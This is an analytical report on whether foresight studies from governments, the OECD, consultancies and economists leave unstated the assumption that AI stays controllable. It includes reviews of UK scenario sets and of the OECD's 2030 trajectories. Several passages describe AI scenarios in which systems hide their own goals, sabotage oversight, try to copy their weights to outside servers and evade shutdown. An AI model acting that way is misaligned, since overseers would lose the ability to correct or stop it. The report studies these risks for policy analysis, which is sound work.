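# Unstated assumptions that AI stays controllable in government, consultancy and economic foresight

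## Foresight, scenarios and the control of AI

Governments, international bodies, consultancies and economists publish many studies of what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to jobs, economic growth and security over the coming decades. These studies commonly vary how fast AI improves, who adopts it, which jobs it displaces or which country leads. A study can also assume, without saying so, that the systems will do what people want and that people could stop them if they did not, by describing only futures in which both are true. The control assumption is the premise that advanced AI will be aligned or controlled well enough for a study to ignore failure. Different kinds of study make this assumption in different places.

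### What different studies of the future claim

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions, through scenarios, surveys or models. Official usage is a little narrower. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight*, from the British Government Office for Science, applies the word to particular methods, such as scenarios and horizon scanning (a systematic search for emerging threats and opportunities). The practical aim is to find out which policies would still work if the world changed, so officials test a policy against several imagined futures and look for where it fails.

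A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and events can prove it wrong. Most forecasting models project past trends forward. An analyst can adjust an input such as GDP growth to get high, medium and low results, but *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) points out that the model still relies on one fixed set of assumptions about how the whole system works. The model becomes less reliable as the world departs from those assumptions.

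A survey of perceived risks shows what its respondents believe, and those beliefs can be mistaken even if the survey records them accurately. For its Global Cybersecurity Outlook, the World Economic Forum asked 409 people from 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, correctly presents the answers as data on perceptions. If a survey asks respondents to rank a closed list of risks, they cannot rank any that its designers left out.

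The conclusions of an economic model are conditional on its premises. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, starts from the premise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In his model, AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He derives that, as computing power expands, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist can still accept this derivation.

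The conclusions therefore depend mostly on the premises, and Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, argues that economists often leave the most fragile ones unwritten, such as secure property rights or AI as something people own. In his view, an economist can legitimately either follow every consideration that might reverse the result, even into politics or military technology, or model one small domain and state its assumptions clearly. He objects to narrow work presented as if it were broad. To illustrate the problem, he imagines ten considerations, each able to reverse the result and each with a 60% chance that the usual view is right. The analysis then holds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That figure relies on the strong assumptions that the ten are independent and that every one is decisive, and one reader objected that the essay gives no clear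 example of a model whose conclusions fail for this reason. Whatever the arithmetic, a limit that a study states openly, such as "we consider only cases in which AI stays under control", is a scope condition that readers can see and allow for, unlike an unwritten assumption.

A scenario set is a group of contrasting accounts of the future, published together and not offered as predictions. According to the Government Office for Science, no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will. Events therefore cannot refute a scenario set as they can a forecast, but the set can still fail its readers by leaving out a future they needed to prepare for.

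### How a scenario set is made

The most common textbook method builds scenarios by crossing two uncertain factors. In the version that the Government Office for Science teaches, workshop participants list the drivers of change in a policy area and chart each one by how much it matters and how certain its outcome is. Drivers that are both important and uncertain become "critical uncertainties". The team turns each of these into a scale between two opposite outcomes, then looks for two independent scales to cross as the scenario axes. Participants describe life in each of the four corners, name it and write it up. In the Office's project on how British society might change by 2050, one axis combined economic growth and technical progress, and the other combined social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four resulting futures included Slow Lane Society and Atomised Society.

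Two axes leave out nearly everything. The authors either hold a remaining factor fixed, so that it takes the same value in all four stories, or leave it to the narrative, where a writer may bring it up in one story and forget it in the next. The sorting happens early, too. A driver whose outcome the participants think certain never becomes an axis, and neither does one they think unimportant. The finished stories give no hint of which judgement removed it. (Other methods take in more factors: the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) combines six uncertainties, one of which includes whether AI will remain controllable.)

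A hypothetical river town behind a levee wants a flood plan for 2050. Its planners combine two levels of rainfall with two levels of population to produce four scenarios, which cover drains, pumps, insurance and school places. The levee holds in all four, although no planner has claimed that levees cannot fail. Because no scenario includes a breach, nobody tests the evacuation road or asks whether the new houses should go on higher ground.

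Some made-up numbers help here. Say that a breach would flood every home behind the levee, and that its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 with today's rain and 1 in 50 with much heavier rain. The average number of homes lost to a breach each year is then the chance multiplied by the homes:

| | 1,000 homes | 5,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain as today | 1 | 5 |
| Much heavier rain | 20 | 100 |

Ignoring the levee matters little in the small, dry town but a hundred times as much in the wet, crowded one, because rain raises the chance of a breach and population raises the damage. Rain and population are the planners' own axes. The planners could reasonably leave the levee to another agency if they stated that limit in the plan and nobody then used the plan to decide whether the town was safe.

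### Alignment, control and two things easily confused with them

AI alignment and AI control are separate things. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Control is people's ability to direct, correct, limit or shut down the system, whatever goals it has.

Misalignment can arise from ordinary training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them it was right but did not make it right more often. In both cases, training had rewarded something close to the intended goal, and the difference showed only later.

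An AI system can have either property without the other. One might run a national power grid exactly as the engineers wish, while over the years the utility has scrapped its manual switching rooms and the staff who knew how to use them have retired. That system is aligned, and all goes well for as long as the alignment lasts, but nobody could stop it. A programming system that tends to plant flaws in the code it writes is misaligned, but it is safely contained if its owner runs it on a machine with no network connection and an engineer checks each line before anyone uses it.

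AI developers make this distinction in their safety plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy as two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model like an untrusted insider in a computer network by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also has separate chapters on building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment.

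Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes this "active" loss from a "passive" one, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control.

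An AI system can also cause harm through ordinary error, without working against its operators. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Operators can deal with such errors as engineers deal with human mistakes, by testing and by introducing systems in stages. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure, and the system does what its user wants. Real cases can combine these categories. Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it off its developer's computers.

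A study can therefore cover unreliable chatbots in one chapter and hackers in another without including a scenario in which people lose control of AI. Misuse scenarios tend to depend on the AI obeying whoever misuses it. A dictator who runs a country through AI, for example, needs AI that obeys him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for much the same reason, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. So a frightening scenario is not evidence that its writers considered loss of control.

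### The control assumption, weak and strong

The weak form of the control assumption is that AI systems will sometimes act against people's intentions, but that these failures will be small and people will notice and correct them before they alter the study's results. The strong form is that AI systems obey their owners however capable they are, so an author can make the imagined AI as powerful as the story requires without considering how it is controlled. The assumption is called "easy alignment" when it implies that keeping AI under control takes little effort.

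Anyone who holds the strong form must also hold the weak one, but an author who holds only the weak form can still describe accidents, regulators and large safety budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. An author can therefore defend the weak form by arguing that any one of these conditions will not be met. In February 2026 the Report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. By July Casper and Mindermann were describing AI behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and as an early warning. Neither judgement shows that the weak form is false for the next few years, but together they mean that authors should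 argue for it rather than assume it.

Experts disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI in the longer run. Some think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find even human extinction plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the likelihood of losing control is uncertain and the severity potentially extreme. In ordinary scenario-making, an important factor with an uncertain outcome is a candidate for an axis. A team that sides with the sceptics could properly leave loss of control out, but readers would want to know the reasons for that judgement about AI.

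The strong form of the assumption, that AI far above human level will stay obedient, goes beyond what at least one leading developer has claimed. The strategy that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work and say that their approach need not be robust to arbitrarily capable systems.

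Five kinds of publication raise the question most directly: government scenario sets, the risk and jobs reports of international bodies, consultancy scenarios, estimates of AI's effect on productivity and GDP, and growth models that treat AI labour (work done by AI systems in place of people) as capital with an owner. Economists who write such studies disagree widely, but mostly about matters other than control. In its chapter on labour markets, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that will determine how large the effects are: how broadly capable AI becomes, how quickly it improves and how fast firms adopt it. The list omits control, although the chapter directly follows the one on loss of control. The division of subjects into chapters probably explains this, but someone who reads only about jobs will not come across the issue.

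The more capable the AI in a scenario, the more it matters that the scenario leaves its assumption of control unstated. Greater capability makes a failure of control more likely, because supervision gets harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens. Shah and colleagues expect to need AI to help supervise AI for this reason. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly do so already, and warn that human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Greater capability also increases the damage from a failure, since people give more capable systems more important work, with wider access and more permissions.

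Shah and colleagues expect general capabilities to grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If so, developers can test their methods at each step, and confidence in control can grow along with capability. But the same researchers think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. A ten-year estimate of what chatbots add to office output depends only on the weak form of the assumption, applied to systems much like those already in use. A growth model in which AI does all the work and its owners collect the returns depends on control holding for systems that nobody has yet been able to test, in an economy where those systems run the banks and power stations.

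## How to tell whether a document assumes that AI stays under control

Hardly any study of the future states outright that it assumes people will stay in control of AI, so a reader has to work out from the rest of the text whether it does. Readers who worry about loss of control may see the assumption in every document that doesn't mention the issue, even where the issue isn't relevant to the subject, while readers who don't worry may take a single reassuring sentence as proof of careful thought.

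### Five treatments of control

Suppose a transport ministry publishes a study of a country whose freight runs on AI dispatch systems by 2040. Its authors could treat control in any of five ways:

| Treatment | What the freight study might say | Unstated assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied as an axis | "In two of our four scenarios, the dispatch systems resist new instructions." | No |
| Fixed as a scope condition | "We consider only cases in which operators can override the systems." | No |
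| Argued for as a finding | "Operators will keep control, because every depot can run by hand and practises doing so monthly." | No |
| Mentioned once, without consequence | "Some experts worry about loss of control." (The other 90 pages never return to it.) | Yes |
| Absent | Nothing | Yes, unless the study concerns narrow or present-day tools |

Readers can check an argument that control will hold, even if it is a bad one. In this case, they can ask the depots when they last practised. The sentence "Developers will surely solve these problems" counts as a passing mention because it contains nothing readers can check.

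A scope condition and a passing mention can each take up one sentence, and a simple way to separate them is to delete that sentence and see what else would have to change. Without its scope condition, the freight study would be claiming lower costs in futures that nobody analysed. Without the remark about worried experts, every number and recommendation would stay as it was. Some sentences fall in between. "We assume that appropriate safeguards are in place", in a footnote on page 60, is formally a scope condition, but if the summary then promises cheaper freight with no conditions attached, most readers will never learn of it. It seems reasonable to count a limit as stated only if someone who reads just the conclusions would know about it. (Whether the limit is a sensible one is a separate question.)

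Documents can often reasonably leave out loss of control. A hospital's study of software that marks possible tumours on X-rays doesn't need to discuss it, and neither does a two-year forecast of how current chatbots will affect office work. The omission becomes harder to justify as the systems studied become more capable and act more independently, though there is no obvious point at which it stops being justified. In a report that starts with today's chatbots and ends with AI running whole ministries in 2045, the omission can be justified in the first chapter but not in the last.

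### Five questions to put to the text

A reader can start by checking what the study varies, which takes only a few minutes: the axes of a scenario set, the indicators in a scorecard, the risks that respondents could choose from in a risk survey, or the parameters of an economic model. If one of these concerns whether AI does what people intend, or whether people can stop it, the study does not simply assume control. Labels can mislead, though. An axis called "trust in AI" usually measures public opinion, and the public may trust a system that nobody can stop. "Strong governance" may mean strict privacy law. Conversely, an economic model may include failures of control under a name such as "yearly probability of disaster". A scenario set without a control axis can also include a story in which control fails, so finding no such item at this stage does not show that the document assumes control.

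The next question is whether AI can cause harm in any of the scenarios without human misuse or error. The reader looks for a system that works against the people in charge of it. This test misses gradual, passive loss of control, in which no system defies anyone. The word "error" is also ambiguous. A developer who rewards the wrong behaviour in training has made a mistake, so a strict reader could attribute every misaligned system to human error. It helps to ask whether people can correct the system once they notice the problem, or whether it goes on resisting them.

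A reader can check who supervises the systems in a document's most capable scenario, because the control assumption matters most there. A good answer identifies a person or an office, what they can see and what they can shut down. "With appropriate human oversight" identifies nobody. But naming a supervisor is easy, and one inspector cannot really supervise ten thousand dispatch systems. A document may also leave supervisors out simply because its subject is what machines can do, and it says little about how people would use them.

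A recommendation that would be useful only if control failed suggests that a document does not assume AI stays under control. A town would not build an evacuation road if it were certain its levee would hold. The equivalent for AI might be a plan for running a power grid by hand after its operators switch off an AI system that has turned against them. A register of large data centres and a duty to report accidents are weaker evidence, because they also help against misuse. A call for "more research on alignment" is weak evidence too if the report has no scenario in which anyone would need that research, since the author may have included it out of habit. Many forecasts and growth models recommend nothing, and this test can't be used on those.

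The last test is to add a loss of control to the study's scenario and check whether its conclusions still hold. For example, in 2038 the freight systems might refuse a new set of priorities, and the ministry might discover that it can't shut them down without emptying the supermarkets. If the conclusions still hold, leaving out this possibility did little damage. If the promised savings disappear, the study depended on AI staying under control. However, any study can fail a test like this. An asteroid strike would also wipe out the savings, and nobody accuses the ministry of a hidden assumption about asteroids. The result also depends on how bad a failure the reader imagines.

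### Where the questions come from

The questions about recommendations and about writing in a failure adapt assumption-based planning, which the American research institute RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. It calls an assumption important if the plans would have to change significantly were it false, which differs from the everyday meaning of the word. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a good deal of money preparing to, but its operational concept would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work does count as important, because the concept relied on them and would have been in serious trouble if they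 had failed.

Dewar and colleagues at RAND read the Army's documents, talked to the officers who wrote them, and agreed with those officers on 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these and left eight unstated. In the sample that the team published, only the unstated assumptions were arguably important. This is a single case, judged by the people who invented the method, but it is a reason not to be reassured by a long list of stated assumptions at the front of a report.

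To show that authors assumed something they never wrote down, Dewar and colleagues rely on the weight of evidence. For the weapons, they would point to how the concept relied on them, how it would suffer without them, and the absence of any discussion of what to do if they failed. The same argument works for the assumption that AI stays under control, and it can be disputed in the same way, since the RAND team expected such claims to be controversial. The team also separates assumptions that authors haven't noticed from ones they have suppressed, such as the assumption that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years. The team could ask the officers whether they had noticed an assumption, but someone with only a published report usually can't ask, so "unstated" is a safer word than "unnoticed".

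They also advise looking at statements about choices, which reveal more about a document's assumptions than statements about quality do. An army's decision to stress offensive operations reveals something about the wars it expects, but its wish for good soldiers doesn't, because every army wants them. Similarly, "AI should be trustworthy" reveals nothing in a foresight report, whereas a proposal to demolish the manual signal boxes by 2035 shows that the ministry expects its software to work without that fallback.

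The method also excludes events such as an asteroid strike, because an event counts against an assumption only if it is a change from today, plausible within the period of the plan, and related to the organisation and its plans. Loss of control over freight systems is plainly related to a freight plan. Whether it is plausible by 2040 needs an argument, and readers who disagree about that will reach different verdicts on the same study. Dewar and colleagues warn against underestimating how quickly change can come and against dismissing a change as irrelevant. As an example of the second error, they recall that Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but decided that it had little to do with their trade.

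Once planners have found an assumption that might fail, they describe a plausible world in which it has failed, treat the failure as certain for the length of the exercise, and ask what the organisation could do now to prepare better. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes the assumptions to look for as load-bearing and vulnerable. Other assumptions don't threaten the plan, because either nothing depends on them or they cannot fail within the planning period.

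At the end of a project, Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight body, checks whether each assumption is a good guide across the range of plausible futures and rewrites it if necessary. According to its manual, workshop groups easily produce long lists of assumptions but struggle to pick out the central ones. The check can work for an assumption that AI stays under control only if the range includes a future in which control fails.

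Intelligence analysts use a related exercise, the key assumptions check. They write down their judgement, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, including unstated ones, and challenge each. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents its techniques as ways to deal with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. The check needs a judgement but not a plan, so it suits forecasts and GDP estimates. If the judgement is that firms will earn a certain return on AI that does most of their work, one premise is that the firms can direct the AI. The reader can then use the question about supervisors to find out who makes that premise true.

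The question about recommendations also comes from "What's the problem represented to be?", a method of policy analysis that the political scientist Carol Bacchi introduced in 1999. Bacchi explains in *WPR and Climate Change* that what people propose to do shows what they want to change, and so what they think the problem is. If a report on AI proposes only retraining schemes, it treats AI as a problem of jobs, even if its introduction lists other problems. The next step is to look for what the policy leaves unquestioned. *An analysis of English national policy approaches to health inequalities*, a study of mental health policy for children and young people, phrases this step as "Where are the silences?" Researchers have applied the method to company sustainability reports as well as legislation, so it can also be used on a consultancy's scenarios.

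In *Governing AI*, Bacchi discusses a study of the European Union's AI Act in which the researchers also read related policy documents, because a single text often gives an incomplete picture of how its authors see the problem. Similarly, an institution that leaves control out of one report may have covered it in another, so a fair reader checks its other publications before concluding that it overlooked the subject.

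A reader can use Bacchi's question without accepting the theory behind it. *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi's WPR approach* places the method in a tradition that follows Michel Foucault in studying power and discourse, and that challenges the habit of taking policy problems as given. The question about harms here rests on a more conventional view, that loss of control could happen or not, whatever any document says.

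The five treatments, the deletion rule, and the choice, wording and order of the questions are a new synthesis of these sources, and nobody has validated them as a research instrument. The questions about recommendations and written-in failure follow RAND's method most closely, while those about axes, harms and supervisors are more of this report's own making.

### A hard case: the OECD's trajectories to 2030

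It can be hard to tell whether a document assumes that AI stays under control. One example is *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026). The paper describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In the accelerating scenario, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities by 2030 and 4 on the two physical ones.

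The scenarios differ in how fast AI capability grows, and their eight variants differ in which abilities move ahead or fall behind, with names like "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". None of them differ in whether AI stays under control or does what people want. The closest thing to an indicator of control is ethics, one of six components of the robotics score. Alignment appears in an annex, which lists training on human feedback among the advances that made models more useful.

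The paper describes machines and says very little about the society around them. The harms it mentions are ordinary errors, with AI making things up and writing insecure code. It has no passage on misuse or loss of control, but it doesn't estimate job losses or economic growth either.

The question about supervisors turns up something more interesting. Each scenario says something about the part people play, and that part shrinks:

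| AI in 2030 | What people do |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review the work |
| Progress slows | Define tasks, give guidance, review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Set high-level directions and bounds |
| Progress accelerates | Collaborate with the systems "where necessary" |
| AGI and superintelligence variants | The text does not say |

Hobbs and colleagues treat human involvement as a measure of what AI still can't do alone. In their scenarios, people review the work of weak systems because those systems need help. As the systems improve, review drops out of the descriptions, although no one in the scenarios has decided to give it up. Yet there is more reason to review a system's important decisions as it becomes able to do more by itself.

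In the accelerating scenario, AI systems are "autonomously working towards broad strategic goals that they can reflect upon and revise". The text doesn't say who set the goals, or whether anyone could veto a revision. It adds that the systems can collaborate with humans "to advance these strategic goals", but a system that can collaborate might still refuse. A worried reader could see this as loss of control described in a cheerful tone, though the text doesn't state that control is lost. The scenario in which progress merely continues comes closer to assuming control, because there the systems "act within these bounds", meaning bounds that people have set, and the text assumes that the bounds hold.

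The two variants of the accelerating scenario describe more capable AI, but neither description mentions the systems' goals, their owners or any means of stopping them. In the AGI variant, AI is at least as capable as people on all nine abilities, because progress on physical tasks has caught up with progress on mental ones. In the superintelligence variant, it surpasses the most capable humans at most or all tasks, perhaps by using far more computing power, data and memory than a human brain. It may be faster and more accurate than people, or able to do kinds of intellectual work that people can't do at all. The paper calls both variants speculative but doesn't rule out any of its scenarios or variants, because the evidence isn't good enough to do so. Some of the experts consulted for it found superintelligence plausible by 2030, so the omission of control can't be excused in the way it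 could be in a study of narrow or present-day tools.

Ignorance doesn't explain the omission either, since the nine experts interviewed included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn about loss of control, and a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute. The eight interview questions were about capability, including how much human interaction it would take to achieve it. Experts replied that the amount of human collaboration is partly "a design choice" and could vary greatly between futures. This would have made a good scenario axis, but it appears only in the annex and has no effect on the rest of the document. Even there, calling it a "design choice" assumes that the designers' choice will hold.

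The paper's main recommendation is that policymakers should consider the full range of trajectories. That is sensible whether or not AI stays under control, so it can't be used to tell whether the paper assumes control. A more informative test is to add a loss of control to one of the scenarios and check whether the paper's conclusions still hold. If the systems in the accelerating scenario revised a goal in 2029 against their operators' wishes, and the operators couldn't stop them, the central conclusion that AI this capable is plausible by 2030 would still be true. Governments might respond by halting development, but Hobbs and colleagues already list policy among the things that could stall progress. The paper's conclusions would be much the same without control, so control isn't an important assumption by RAND's definition.

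On balance, the paper leaves out loss of control as a matter of stated scope. Its introduction offers a "baseline" consisting of "a range of plausible trajectories for AI progress by 2030". That describes an account of capability, which is what the paper provides. The OECD's page for the paper likewise presents the scenarios as a starting point for analysing later developments and their impacts. The OECD says on its AI policy site that the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In that use, at least, the report's chapter on loss of control covered what the paper left out.

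There is a reasonable case for the opposite verdict. The paper describes what it covers but never says that it leaves out the question of control, so readers have to infer this limit. A minister who follows its advice to consider "the full range of possible AI trajectories" could easily believe that the four scenarios are the full range, although the paper does say that they aren't exhaustive. A sentence in the introduction stating that the paper doesn't examine control would have settled the matter.

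The verdict also covers only the OECD paper. A finance ministry might take the paper's accelerating scenario, add a forecast of tax revenue and publish the result. That forecast would depend on somebody being able to direct the AI and collect the income. Nothing in the OECD paper supports that, so the control assumption would be the ministry's own.

### How common the assumption is

It is hard to count how many documents make the assumption, because if two careful readers can disagree about the OECD paper, they will disagree about others. A systematic count would start with a list of foresight documents chosen before anyone had checked them for the assumption. At least two people would then separately apply the same questions to each document and publish how often they disagreed. They would also need to record each document's subject, so that studies of X-ray software don't inflate the total.

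Claims about how many foresight documents assume that AI stays under control are based on selected examples, often reports from prominent organisations or ones that illustrate a critic's point especially well. Such examples can show that the assumption occurs in influential work and what depends on it there, but not that most foresight documents make it.

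## Government scenarios that vary control and those that do not

The OECD's trajectories to 2030 vary how fast AI improves and leave control out. Both of the British government's scenario sets for 2030 include an axis for whether AI behaves as people want, and in the newer set that axis produces the most alarming scenario. A foresight team can evidently include control in an ordinary scenario exercise, but the British sets also show that the subject can be neglected later even when it has its own axis.

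### The first British set

The Government Office for Science developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* in 2023 to provide material for that November's AI Safety Summit, and published them in April 2025. The team grouped 27 small uncertainties into five large ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

Each of the five axes had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios. Because safety was an axis, half of the original 32 combinations included unsafe AI. The vote could still have removed all of these, but someone would have had to decide to leave them out.

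At the "less safe" end of the axis, safety measures lag behind the technology, and organisations deploy AI before anyone has fully evaluated it. Some critical systems rely on AI because people valued its usefulness over safety. Models make biased decisions or produce harmful content. At the "more safe" end, safety measures keep pace, and models are interpretable and follow widely accepted social values. Neither description mentions AI that resists its operators, although controllability is among the smaller uncertainties listed under the axis. A reader could easily picture the "less safe" end as buggy, biased software without considering loss of control.

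The Government Office for Science rated five AI scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. Unpredictable Advanced AI got a 1, AI "Wild West" got a 2, AI Disappoints and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge each got a 4, and AI Disrupts the Workforce got a 5.

The 4 for Knife's Edge is odd. In that scenario, highly capable AI is spreading quickly through the economy, and one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. It is hard to see how anyone could then know that the system deserved a 4. The Office seems to have reconsidered, since in 2026 it gave the scenario's successor a 1, which it said reflected the themes more accurately.

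### The Security axis in the 2026 set

The Government Office for Science wrote its June 2026 scenarios with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced AI. They kept the earlier method but rewrote all the scenarios, which now have six axes: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

"Security" is the old "Safety" axis, renamed and partly redefined. At the bottom, AI systems "often act unintendedly" and "evade human control", and nobody can fully explain their reasoning. Malfunctions and malicious use are common and do severe damage. At the top, systems "act as intended" and "remain within human control", people can understand how they reason, and malfunctions and malicious use are rarer and less damaging. These descriptions address control much more directly than the 2023 wording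 did.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | What happens under "Security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes delete emails or fall to hijackers, with little fallout; fake media damages trust |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Rogue systems cause outages; attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended; AI defences stop most large attacks |
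| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended; serious misuse persists |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides goals of its own and runs critical systems |

(These scores come from the text of each scenario. The written descriptions of the accompanying charts differ slightly and put Slow Burn's Security at around 5.)

In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. During training, the leading system has picked up goals that lead it to resist control and gain influence, and its operators don't know. It covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each repair appears to work, and the system's reasoning is too opaque to check. Some people raise concerns, but others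 dismiss them because the United States is in an arms race with China. By 2030 people are rubber-stamping recommendations they struggle to understand. The Office's outlook to 2040 includes the possibility that such a system might go to extremes to keep or extend its power, which in the worst case could threaten human existence.

Open Frontier may be more useful to a sceptical official, because it doesn't depend on superhuman AI. In the scenario, progress has slowed, and AI beats people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Many companies offer capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Operators occasionally lose control of a system through misalignment, sabotage or a failure that spreads from one AI agent to others. The rogue systems then coordinate huge numbers of copies of themselves, gather resources, evade shutdown and become more capable.

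Slow Burn has the same capability score as Open Frontier and similar cuts to safety research, but its Security score is 4. Its organisations give AI less access and autonomy, and its defenders keep up with attackers. So the Office doesn't assume that capability alone determines whether AI stays under control. Open Frontier is weaker on how control would be lost. Its AI still needs people to step in from time to time and has trouble retaining what it learns after deployment, and the Office doesn't explain how such systems could survive people's attempts to shut them down. It doesn't say whether their numbers alone might be enough.

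The first set had two scenarios with the highest capability score, one with a Safety score of 1 and the other with a score of 4. In the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science merged them into Take-Off, so an official can no longer compare a world where better-than-expert AI obeys people with one where it doesn't. The Office pairs high capability with low security on the grounds that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, especially when capability improves quickly. That is plausible as a tendency, but anyone who wants to know how much a policy depends on control would have to write the missing scenario by copying Take-Off and making its AI obedient.

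### The economy in Take-Off

The economic parts of Take-Off could almost come from a different scenario. A partnership between the American government and the leading AI companies is "directing millions" of AI remote workers. Growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. In the outlook to 2040, unless governments intervene, the gains go overwhelmingly to whoever controls computing infrastructure, energy and capital.

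Yet in the same story an AI system already runs critical systems and is secretly working against its overseers. What it does next would determine whether the owners of data centres are still collecting the returns in 2040. The Office covers this in a separate paragraph about devastating harms but doesn't carry it into its outlook for growth or income distribution. Its table of economic assumptions describes Take-Off as rapid growth, an investment boom and an elite that captures most of the gains, and doesn't mention control.

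This is reasonably defensible for 2030. An AI system that hides its goals has every reason to keep doing its job well, so the economy might look normal until the system stops doing so. The defence is much weaker for 2040. A Treasury official who used only the economic pages would adopt the strong form of the control assumption, even though the scenario is about control failing.

Elsewhere the Government Office for Science does connect control with jobs. According to its evidence annex, organisations will give secure systems more access and less supervision, and will therefore replace more workers. Take-Off has the highest score for labour displacement despite the lowest Security score, because in the plot race pressure and the system's own deception lead people to rely on AI that they shouldn't trust. Employers act on how safe they believe AI to be, and they can be wrong about that for years.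 An economic forecast that treats widespread adoption as a sign that AI is under control would not account for such mistakes.

### Misalignment and misuse on one scale

The Office says that it changed "Safety" to "Security", along with some other titles, to make the contents of the axes clearer. The contents also changed, which is more important. The first set put misuse under the level and distribution of use, while the 2026 set groups it with alignment, control and interpretability and combines all four into a single score.

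The problem is clear in Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, which both score 4. In Slow Burn, funding cuts have held back safety research and agents still surprise their operators, but this does little harm, partly because few organisations trust AI with much. In Transformation Economy, researchers have made significant progress in getting AI to follow its operators' intentions, but criminals and hostile states still get substantial help from open-weight models. A minister who sees only the scores can't tell whether the risk comes from AI behaving in ways its operators didn't intend or from people using it to do harm.

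The two problems often need different remedies. In Take-Off, developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, partly to limit misuse, and the leading systems resist jailbreaking. Terrorists could still do great harm if they got hold of the underlying technology. But Take-Off is a 1 in large part because of a system that its authorised owners run on their own computers, and restricting who can use it does not address that problem.

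There is some justification for combining misalignment and misuse on one axis. Monitoring, access limits and emergency plans help with both, and a hospital that has lost its records may not care at first whether a hacker or a rogue agent deleted them. A seventh axis would also double the number of extreme combinations, from 64 to 128. The narratives describe misalignment and misuse separately, so a careful reader can still tell them apart. But it would have been easy to print a separate number for each under the same heading.

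The scores also don't reflect passive loss of control. In Transformation Economy, people keep final approval of important strategic decisions but "override AI less and less", which gradually erodes human influence. The Office discusses this under labour displacement, and adds in its outlook to 2040 that people will probably lose more and more power even if the systems remain secure. "Secure" here therefore means that the AI does what its operators intend and that attackers don't cause too much trouble, even though the operators may be losing the ability to overrule it. In its own evidence annex, however, the Office counts the gradual handing over of decisions as one way people could lose control.

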